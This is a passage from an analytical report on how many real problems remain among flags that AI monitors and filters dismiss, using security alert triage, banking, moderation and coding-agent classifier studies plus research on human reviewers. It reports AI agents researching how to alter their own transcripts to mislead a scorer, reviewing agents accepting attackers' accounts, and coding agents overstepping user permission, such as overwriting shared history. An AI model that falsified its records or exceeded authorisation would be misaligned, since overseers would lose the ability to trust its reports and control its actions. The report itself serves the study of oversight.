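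Worse, a team that trusts the 80% catch rate will underestimate how many problems it misses. It will divide 3.2 by 0.8 and conclude that the pile held four real problems a day, of which the AI missed less than one, when 6.8 a day actually go unseen. More AI reviews will not correct this error if the reviewers all accept the same explanation.

### Why AI reviewers dismiss real attacks

AI reviewers can also make mistakes without favouring the agent under review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, compares five common ways of organising an AI agent for alert triage. Each agent started from a single alert and searched a company's recorded logs for evidence before dismissing or escalating the alert. The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The best approach missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

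The records of the agents' work suggest three causes. One is that the agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened, when it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. When their searches found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

They also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, and four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records before dismissals. A sensible triage process would investigate more before dismissing an alert, because a dismissed alert, unlike an escalated one, may not get another look.

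The third cause is directly relevant to the value of a second look. Two of the approaches had the agent check its own decision before finishing. In one, the agent reviewed and revised its answer, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In the other, it wrote and answered questions to test its answer, which corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. When reviewing, the agent mostly reinterpreted evidence it had already collected. If a company wants an AI to recheck discounted flags, asking the same agent whether it is sure could be worse than not rechecking them.

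### Giving the reviewer a fresh start

The same researchers built a system called AIDA that divides the work among several agents. One agent decides what evidence to look for, and another runs the searches. The first then commits to a proposed decision in writing. A third agent, which took no part in the first one's reasoning, tries to challenge that decision, and a fourth acts as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. Every step goes into a record that the agents can add to but not rewrite.

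AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It used the same underlying model as the five other approaches, so the improvement came from how the researchers organised the work. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a right one. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to people, while the others sent 8.5% to 14.0%, but most of the extra alerts were real attacks. It escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false alarm rate of 1.2%, based on a calculation from the published scores.

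If those rates held for the hypothetical set of discounted flags, AIDA would send human reviewers nearly all of the ten real problems, along with about 580 false alarms. People could read these in 49 hours, so having AIDA recheck every discounted flag would only double their current workload.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rates would hold. Almost a fifth of the alerts in the test were real, compared with one in 4,950 in the pile. The attack alerts were also very similar. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The agents did not have this information, and the five simpler approaches look worse because they missed so many similar alerts. But the test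 provides little evidence of how AIDA would handle a varied pile of flags that another model had already dismissed.

### Other models, other evidence and human checks

The most common answer to shared error is to use a different model for the second look. OpenAI's monitoring staff have said they check each session several times with different monitors, including older models. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already begun to reconstruct the July attack with its own open-source models by the time the two companies made contact, so at least one side of the investigation did not rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

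The evidence for this reply is thin. AIDA worked almost as well with a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, which shows that the design does not depend on one developer's model. Hall and Thompson tested auditors from three companies and are only beginning to study whether a model is lenient towards others from the same company. Neither result measures how many of the real problems that one model wrongly clears would be caught by another, which is what a monitoring team needs to know. Two models could each catch 80% of real problems and miss the same 20%. This might easily happen when a transcript contains a plausible lie, since both models would read it.

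Different evidence is a better defence against that. In the backup example, a record of where the clean-up instruction came from would expose the mistake even to a model that tends to believe the agent. Some of the evidence should also come from outside the transcript. The agents in the July incident researched ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all were small and obvious experiments.

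The investigators tested how complete their evidence was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The method revealed gaps in the record, but it could not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had understood what it read.

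Human spot checks can test that understanding, and METR's investigators tried them. They found it hard because short extracts made little sense without a lot of context, and the reviewing agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents had also chosen which extracts to flag for the investigators, so checking those could expose a false account of an extract, but not an important event that the agents had left out.

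A flag on a single short run should be much easier to check than a week of activity by hundreds of agents. But a person who reads the AI's summary first may accept its version of events, just as the second reviewing agent accepted the attackers' version. The team can reduce this risk by choosing flags at random from those the AI has cleared, and by having people judge each run before they see the AI's assessment.

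## How many real problems the discounted flags contain

Closing the flags an AI has cleared without human review does little harm if almost none of them are real problems, but it is reckless if one in four is. Measurements from computer security, banking and AI agents cover most of that range, and content moderation adds some weaker evidence.

Part of the spread arises because researchers report two different figures under similar names. One is a layer's miss rate, the share of the real problems reaching it that it wrongly closes. The other is the base rate of the pile of closed flags. If p is the share of incoming flags that are real, m the layer's miss rate and h the share of harmless flags it closes, then

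base rate of the pile = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

In the invented example, layer two's miss rate is about 10.5%, yet only about one in 4,950 closed flags is a real problem. A team needs the miss rate to know how much protection it loses by closing flags. It also needs to know what share of the closed flags are real problems, so it can estimate how much reading it would take to recover that protection.

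### Network alerts at a research centre

The 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite for real attacks among SOC alerts comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They compared these alerts with the centre's forensic reports on the eleven successful attacks in that period.

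The 0.01% describes only some of the 115.6 million alerts, because Yang and colleagues sorted by cause only those raised from December 2020 onward. By then, the SOC had better rules, and software had begun to block some attackers automatically.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
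| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The 1,114 alerts in the top row came from only three attacks. One, on a database server where an account had no password, produced 1,101 alerts, and the other two produced 12 and one. So about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, but there was one such attack for every 4.8 million alerts.

The number of alerts a filter wrongly closes is a poor guide to the number of attacks it hides. A filter could have closed 1,000 of the 1,101 alerts about the database server and still left about a hundred for an analyst to notice. The third attack, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, raised a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000 others, so closing that one alert would have hidden it. Even the database server alerts were easier to lose than their number suggests, because 1,069 of them, or 97%, concerned the same kind of repeated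 login attempt, and one badly written suppression rule could have removed all of those.

The database attacker had also scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines about a month earlier, from the same internet address. The scans took place on five different days and raised five alerts, which did not attract attention. Whether those five were real problems depends on whether failed attacks count. The share of alerts that are real is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and more than a quarter if failed attempts are included.

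The study identifies real attacks from the SOC's own investigations, which cover only attacks that somebody discovered. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained 24% may include attacks the SOC missed. If one in 3,000 of those alerts belonged to an unnoticed attack, the number in the top row would double. Reading every alert would still have missed some attacks, since the network alerts did not reveal four of the 11 known ones. Account owners found two of those four, and other people or tools found the other two.

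The study measures incoming alerts at one SOC with an unusually open network. It gives p for that SOC, but it doesn't test a filter, so it gives no miss rate. To reduce the number of alerts, the SOC's monitoring tool merged repeated scans from one address into a single alert that didn't list the machines scanned. The researchers had to identify the victims from connection logs, which the SOC keeps for only two years. A team that closes flags "with a record" may later find that the record lacks the detail needed to judge them.

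Analysts most want to silence the alerts on legitimate activity, which make up almost half the total. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do so. Triage deals with the alerts a rule produces, whereas an exclusion permanently narrows the rule. An exclusion therefore leaves no closed alerts that someone could later sample to count mistakes.

### What a miss rate of 1.36% means

Sophos, a security company, runs a security operations centre (SOC) for many clients. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe the software it uses to reduce the number of alerts its analysts must review. AACT predicts whether analysts would investigate a new alert, based on how they recently handled alerts of the same type or about the same user or machine. If the predicted probability that they would investigate is below a threshold,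 the software closes the alert before any analyst sees it.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. This means the software wrongly closed about 14 of every 1,000 alerts that deserved an investigation. The rate is a share of those alerts, not of all the alerts it closed.

Estimating the share of closed alerts that were real problems requires an assumption. In the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues used to evaluate the software, analysts investigated 161,886 of about 1.2 million alerts, or 13.5%. If they investigated the same share of the 3.1 million, that makes about 417,000 alerts. A miss rate of 1.36% then implies that about 5,700 of the 1.9 million closed alerts were wrongly closed, or one in 330. Misreading 1.36% as the share of closed alerts that were wrongly closed would give nearly 26,000, or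 one in 74.

Suppose one in 330 discounted alerts is worth investigating and, as in the invented example, each review costs $5 and reviewers recognise 80% of real problems. Reviewing every discounted alert would then pay for itself if each recovered alert averted about $2,100 of harm. But "worth investigating" is a much weaker standard than "successful attack", the one used in the Illinois study, and most investigations presumably concern events that would never have cost $2,100.

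For all but two of the wrongly closed alerts that Turcotte and colleagues traced, the same incident raised another alert that the software passed on for review. In both exceptions, analysts had mislabelled alerts and the software had learned from the wrong labels. Two is a minimum, because people saw only a sample of the alerts the software closed.

That sample is the main strength of the study. Turcotte and colleagues draw closed alerts from every category, send them to analysts, and keep the software's own closures out of the software's training data. But they don't report the sample size, so readers can't tell how precise the 1.36% is. Analysts normally see the software's threat score beside each alert, and the team doesn't say whether it hides the score during these checks. If the score is visible, some analysts will agree with it too readily, and the true miss rate will be higher than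 1.36%.

The threshold affects the result at least as much as the alerts do. On past Sophos alerts, the same method with a threshold of 0.5 missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. With a more cautious threshold, it could remove 34% of all alerts and miss 1.5% of the investigated ones. On a public dataset from a simulated network, it removed 95% of alerts and missed 9%. In live use, Sophos sets the threshold to match the miss rate that users will accept. The 1.36% therefore reflects a decision about acceptable risk, and another SOC could not expect the same figure just from installing the software.

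Other filters have lower reported losses. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that its filter, which was already in use with customers, removed 82% of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1% of malicious ones. That figure is also a share of the real alerts, so it doesn't show how many there were.

### A vendor's count of low-severity alerts

Intezer, which sells an AI system that investigates security alerts, published a study in 2026 of more than 25 million alerts the system had examined. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts that other tools had labelled low-severity or informational. On endpoints, such as laptops and servers, the figure was nearly 2%. The Hacker News presents the results as an argument for investigating every alert.

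These are shares of incidents, so they correspond to the share a team would miss if it ignored every low-severity alert. A 1% miss rate is lower than the 1.36% that Sophos accepted for AACT, so a supporter of automatic closing could cite the same study just as fairly.

The Hacker News estimates that an average organisation with 450,000 alerts misses about 54 real threats a year, and describes this as 1% of the total. But 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. 54 would be 1% if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, but the article doesn't give that number. It also doesn't give the number of low-severity alerts, so the share of them that are real threats is unknown.

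Another result in the study is more worrying for anyone who lets one tool close another's alerts. Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of those cases, or about 1,300, the security software on the machine had already marked the threat as "mitigated". Even if every alert without an active infection was also marked "mitigated", at least one in 61 alerts with that label would have been a live infection.

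The article doesn't explain how Intezer chose which alerts to follow up with a memory scan. If it chose the suspicious ones, the rate among ordinary "mitigated" alerts would be lower. Intezer also used its own product to determine which alerts were real. It sent fewer than 2% of alerts to a human analyst and reports that the system's verdicts were 98% accurate. A 2% error rate across 25 million alerts would mean 500,000 wrong verdicts, and a small bias in those could easily change a finding about 1% of incidents. The memory scans are stronger evidence because they look for malware running on the machine.

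### What U.S. Bank found below its cap

American banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software raises alerts about transactions, and staff investigate them and decide whether to file a report. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), U.S. Bank set its software from April 2004 to produce a fixed number of certain alerts each month. The bank could instead have set a level of risk and investigated every transaction that exceeded it. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that the bank based the number on its staffing and resources.

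A fixed cap on the number of alerts works poorly when conditions change. If suspicious activity doubles, the workload stays the same and more of the activity goes unreviewed. A fixed risk threshold would produce more alerts, so managers could see that they need more staff.

The bank knew roughly how much it was missing because its staff investigated a limited number of transactions that fell outside the alert limits, a procedure known as below-threshold testing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, these tests regularly showed that the bank should have filed reports on more than 25% of the transactions tested, and in some cases on as many as 80%.

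These base rates are very high. In the invented example, only one in seven of the flags that layer two passes to people is real, while at U.S. Bank at least one in four of the tested transactions below the cut-off should have been reported.

In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering work told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer also warned that a regulator could easily argue that the test results should lead the bank to investigate more alerts. According to FinCEN, two subordinates told another officer, LaFontaine, that the caps made the system inadequate, and the bank's regulator warned the bank about the caps several times.

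According to FinCEN's formal assessment (2018), the bank kept the caps and stopped the tests that had exposed them. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully violated its duties to maintain an adequate monitoring programme and to report suspicious activity. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the total cost to the bank was $613 million. Ncontracts, a vendor of compliance products, reports that the bank failed to file 1,528 reports, covering $318 million, in one six-month period.

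The bank examined only a limited number of transactions below the cap, so the tests don't establish that a quarter of all those below it were suspicious. If the bank chose transactions just under the cap, as is common when testing a threshold, the rate further down would have been lower. A suspicious activity report also requires only grounds for suspicion, and many never lead to a criminal case. But the bank's own staff made these judgements, and they had little reason to exaggerate, because every additional report they recommended made their employer look worse.

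This case also shows that a sampling policy is not enough on its own. U.S. Bank checked what it was discarding and got a clear answer, but nobody made it act on the results. It stopped measuring instead, which was the easiest way to avoid more bad numbers.

### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would need much more confidence before removing a post, and that they would check for less serious violations only in posts users had reported. The company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. A post that the old threshold would have removed but the new one leaves up resembles a discounted flag, because the software detected it but with too little confidence to act.

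In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly half from the previous quarter. The report also covered prevalence, the estimated share of content views that included rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase in violent and graphic content partly to more people sharing it and partly to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes.

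The increase was only two or three views in every 10,000, but it means that people saw roughly 30% to 50% more violent and graphic content than before. Neither figure gives the number of violating posts that the higher threshold left up.

The comparison is weak for several reasons. Meta changed the threshold, the range of violations it searched for and some of the rules themselves at about the same time. When a company narrows its definition of hateful content, some posts stop counting as violations even though the posts are the same. Meta also didn't keep any group of users on the old system. The figure for mistakes covers the United States, while the prevalence figures cover Facebook as a whole. Removing fewer posts will usually reduce the number of mistaken removals even if the software is no more accurate. News events also affect how much violent material people share from quarter to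 quarter.

Prevalence is a poor measure of how many real problems the discarded flags contain, because it counts views. A thousand abusive posts that only their targets read will hardly affect it. In a direct test, reviewers would judge a random sample of posts that scored between the old and new thresholds, without knowing the scores.

### Agent actions that a second stage cleared

The most direct evidence for AI agents concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Some safe actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. For the rest, a quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons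 through the same information before deciding. If the second stage clears the action, it goes ahead and the user never learns that the first stage flagged it.

Anthropic published error rates after each stage, which makes it possible to work out what the second stage did to the flags it received.

| Test | Error rate after stage one | Error rate after both stages | Share of stage one's flags that stage two cleared |
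|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Misses on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the dangerous real actions that the first stage had flagged, close to the 10.5% in the invented example.

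The 11% comes from about five actions out of 52, so the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 22%. Anthropic's researchers collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes actions that nobody noticed. The larger synthetic set gives a more precise figure, but it contains deliberate attempts to leak data, while in most of the real cases an agent went too far in trying to help.

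In most of the misses the researchers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request to clean up as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

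The deleted backups from the earlier example involve a similar confusion about permission. Claude Code's classifier couldn't mistake an instruction in a text file for one from the user, because it reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the contents of files. But it could still allow the deletion if the user had said something vague about freeing space. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) supports stating explicitly what the user has authorised as a remedy. This outside study ran 372 cases on each of three coding agents, including Claude Code.

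The classifier's error rates alone don't show what share of the cleared flags are real, because Anthropic doesn't report how often agents attempt something dangerous in ordinary use. If one in 10,000 actions that reach the classifier is dangerous, about one in 7,800 of the flags that the second stage clears is real. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in 780 is real. A company that knows the error rates precisely could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about the share of real problems among the flags it closes.

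A later test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands and allowed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so if they had also reviewed the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 5% of what it missed. Someone whose job is to review cleared flags should do better, because the testers were trying to finish a coding task.

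Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that a separate safety monitor had flagged for review. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those in which users approved actions themselves. The share among all sessions is probably much lower, since these had already been flagged. Anthropic also did not assign sessions to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people do in each. But the result confirms that the classifier lets some serious harm through in ordinary work, and that a separate monitor looking at whole sessions can find some of it.

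### Why the answers differ

Two recent tests of AI reviewers show how much the share of dismissed cases that are real depends on the base rate alone. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of security investigations, missed 14 of 475 real incidents, or 2.9%. AIDA, the multi-agent system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, missed seven of 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. Although these miss rates are almost equal, about one in 18 of the cases dismissed by the *SIR-Bench* agent was real, compared with one in 145 for AIDA.

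The main reason is that 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench were real, compared with 18% in AIDA's test. The SIR-Bench agent also cleared fewer of the harmless cases, so its mistakes made up a larger share of the cases it cleared. If a filter with a 3% miss rate closed nearly all the harmless Illinois alerts, about one closed alert in 430,000 would belong to a successful attack.

| Closed pile | Miss rate | Share of the pile that is real | Who judged |
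|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench agent | 2.9% | 1 in 18 | Benchmark labels |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 1 in 145 | Benchmark labels |
| AACT at Sophos | 1.36% | About 1 in 330 (estimate) | Analysts, on a sample |
| Claude Code, second stage | About 11% | Unknown | Employees who noticed a problem |
| U.S. Bank, below the cap | Unknown | 1 in 4 or more of those tested | The bank's own staff |

"Real" means something different in almost every row, so the table doesn't rank the systems. It shows why a company shouldn't assume that the base rate in someone else's study applies to its own discounted flags. A miss rate is somewhat easier to apply elsewhere, as long as the threshold and the kinds of problems are similar.

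Thresholds differ because organisations set them for different purposes. Sophos started with the losses users would accept and closed as many alerts as that allowed. U.S. Bank started with the number of alerts its staff could handle and accepted whatever losses followed. Anthropic tuned its first stage to catch as much as possible and uses the second to reduce false alarms, which would otherwise interrupt people's work. From the same flags, these approaches would produce very different sets of discounted ones. Only the Sophos approach requires the organisation to know its miss rate in advance.

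The number of known problems also depends on whether anyone has checked the discounted flags. The Illinois figures and the 52 actions in Anthropic's test both depend on problems that somebody had already discovered, so they leave out problems with no obvious trace. Sophos and U.S. Bank had people examine items that the software had passed over, but such checks are uncommon in research on alert filters. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey used evidence from working SOCs, while most relied on public benchmarks, simulations or synthetic data. In those tests the researchers already know the right answers, so they don't have to open a closed alert to find out what it contains.

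## How reviewers perform when they are sent more flags

Opening more of the discounted flags helps only if reviewers recognise the real problems among them. The earlier calculations used a recognition rate of 80%, whether one flag in seven is real or one in 4,950. The rate could be much lower in the discounted pile, because people overlook things that rarely appear, respond less to alerts that are usually wrong, and defer to a system that has already classified something as harmless. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

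### Rare problems are easier to miss

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target that was sometimes absent. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect, because "prevalence" is their word for the base rate.

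Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed two causes, which Kunar and colleagues summarise. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items stays about the same.

Reviewers are partly right to want stronger evidence. Suppose a reviewer notices a detail that is 100 times as likely to appear in a real problem as in a harmless run. A flag with that detail is about 94% likely to be real if it comes from the group that layer two passes on, which has 85 real flags and 500 harmless ones. It is only 2% likely to be real if it comes from the discounted pile, which has 10 real flags and 49,495 harmless ones. A reviewer asked whether such a discounted flag is real should say no, and will be right 49 times out of 50. But if a real problem does $10,000 of harm, a 2% chance of one is an expected loss of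 $200, far more than the $5 cost of another look. So the team should ask reviewers whether a discounted flag deserves a closer look, not whether it is real.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. They spread these over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Knowing that the second session was an experiment may also have made them more careful.

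Finding a tumour depends partly on looking in the right place, whereas reviewing flags mostly means judging what is already on the screen. Prevalence affects that kind of judgement too. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when they were only as common as non-targets. Forensic science trainees did no better than novices.

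The most relevant data on very rare targets come from a phone game, Airport Scanner, in which players look for illegal items in X-rays of luggage. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million trials. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group that included 30 of the 78 kinds of item. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Real problems in the discounted pile are rarer still, at 0.02%.

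The players weren't professionals, however, and had nothing at stake. The other 48 kinds of item each appeared more often, so players saw something illegal fairly regularly. They may also have failed to recognise a rare item because they had hardly ever seen one. The game is therefore a better guide to how reviewers would handle a new kind of attack than to how they would handle all the flags they are sent.

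A small cybersecurity experiment replicated the effect. Kaspersky describes how Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students handle emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried malware. The students were worse at spotting attacks when attacks were rarer. Each student handled 300 emails, so those in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, and missing one changed a student's score by a third.

Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Laboratory searches are also much faster than flag reviews. In the experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people typically took about three seconds to decide that a simple display contained no target. Some misses at that speed are slips of the finger, which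 are less likely in a five-minute review. However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that the effect occurs even without feedback if people know the base rate, and anyone assigned to a pile of discounted flags knows that nearly all are harmless.

The company in the invented example therefore can't assume that the catch rate measured on the flags layer two passes on would hold for the flags it discounts. The table shows what reviewing all the discounted flags would achieve at three catch rates, with costs unchanged.

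| Share of real problems recognised | Found per day | Hours of review per problem found | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, the earlier assumption | 8 | 516 | about $31,000 |
| 70%, as in the 2005 experiment at 1% prevalence | 7 | 589 | about $35,000 |
| 27%, as for the rarest items in the phone game | 2.7 | 1,528 | about $92,000 |

A low recognition rate would also distort an audit. If the team corrects its results on the assumption that reviewers recognise 80% of real problems, but they recognise only 27%, it will estimate that layer two wrongly closes 3.4 real problems a day instead of ten.

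### Repeated and unhelpful alerts

Alert fatigue can make people less responsive even to alerts they have seen and understood. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

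Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative drop, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year.

If the 30% drop applied to every extra reminder, sending more could eventually reduce the total number that a clinician accepts. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there is one per visit would accept an average of 0.20 per visit with one reminder, 0.28 with two, 0.29 with three and 0.27 with four. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

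But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, rather than sending more reminders to the same clinicians. The extra reminders may also have been less useful, in which case clinicians were right to reject more of them. Nobody reviewed the rejected reminders to find out, and the researchers note that many rejections are appropriate.

The study also counts against the idea that people simply tire of alerts. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept them. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccinations in patients over 65 showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. However, in an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about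 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Removing bad alerts seems to help, but a lower override rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are behaving differently. In another study they cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The same drop could occur with no change in the pharmacists' behaviour. Suppose they had accepted seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept seven of every 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

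*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Some wards disabled alarms after nurses' fatigue became unsustainable. Asking staff whether they feel tired of alerts may not reveal the problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because staff didn't rely on the alerts.

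These studies don't measure how reviewers' treatment of the flags that layer two passes on changes when discounted flags are added to their queue. If reviewers recognise 80% of the problems among the discounted flags, fatigue would have to lower their catch rate on the passed-on flags by 9.4 percentage points to cancel the gain from reading the discounted ones, but a fall of 3.2 points would be enough if they recognise only 27%.

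### Accurate alerts about harmless events

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Other interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event happened, from benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched something legitimate. For example, a rule may correctly flag an outdated version of Java on a machine the company has decided not to update.

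Most flags on AI agents are probably closer to benign triggers. When an agent deletes old backups on a user's orders, the probe correctly detects a destructive action. A more accurate probe would still flag the deletion, and the reviewer would still have to determine whether the user authorised it. To clear such flags quickly, reviewers need to know who gave the instruction and what the deleted files were for.

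A poor rule can also be hard to remove. One SOC had a customer that apparently sold a folding table called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because the phrase is also a database command. The analysts couldn't switch off the rule without losing its protection against real attacks.

Alahmadi and colleagues recorded analysts' opinions but didn't measure how many attacks the analysts missed. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. One participant estimated that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another estimated that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Some of the disagreement may arise because people differ on whether benign triggers count as false positives.

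According to the interviews, analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks also tend to report anything suspicious, because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. This protects the analysts but leaves the customer with more alarms to read.

The average organisation in a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them, and investigated 37%, according to TechSpective. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the survey and benefits if customers believe that people can't keep up. At these rates, each person would handle about 229 investigations a day, or roughly one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift, so either software does much of the work or many of the investigations are very brief. The survey does not show how many attacks were among the uninvestigated 63%.

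### Alerts that people received but did not act on

The 2013 breach at Target shows that an alert can reach the right people and still achieve nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system a few months earlier. It detected the attackers' malware, which was designed to steal customers' card data, and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature.

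A rule that someone must see every alert would not have prevented this, because two teams had already received the alert. The researchers suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the new system's alarms. That is plausible, but the account doesn't show how many other alerts the Minneapolis team had to handle or why it ignored this one.

The CyberTipline has a similar problem on a national scale. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to this service, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed platform staff, police and others for a study published in 2024. They found that investigators received more reports than they could handle, and that many reports contained too little information for investigators to tell whether they might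 lead to a child in danger.

Automated reporting can make this harder. If nobody at the platform has opened a file, investigators in the United States may need a warrant to look at it. Reporting files unseen can therefore save the platform's reviewers time but create more work for the police. An AI company that forwards discounted flags without the evidence needed to judge them would likewise create more work for its reviewers.

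### When a monitor has already said "harmless"

People who review discounted flags usually know that layer two has dismissed them. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested how seeing an AI's verdict affects experts. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked first without AI, then three times with sham AI results that the researchers had prepared. Twelve of these results were wrong, including four that called an abnormal X-ray clear.

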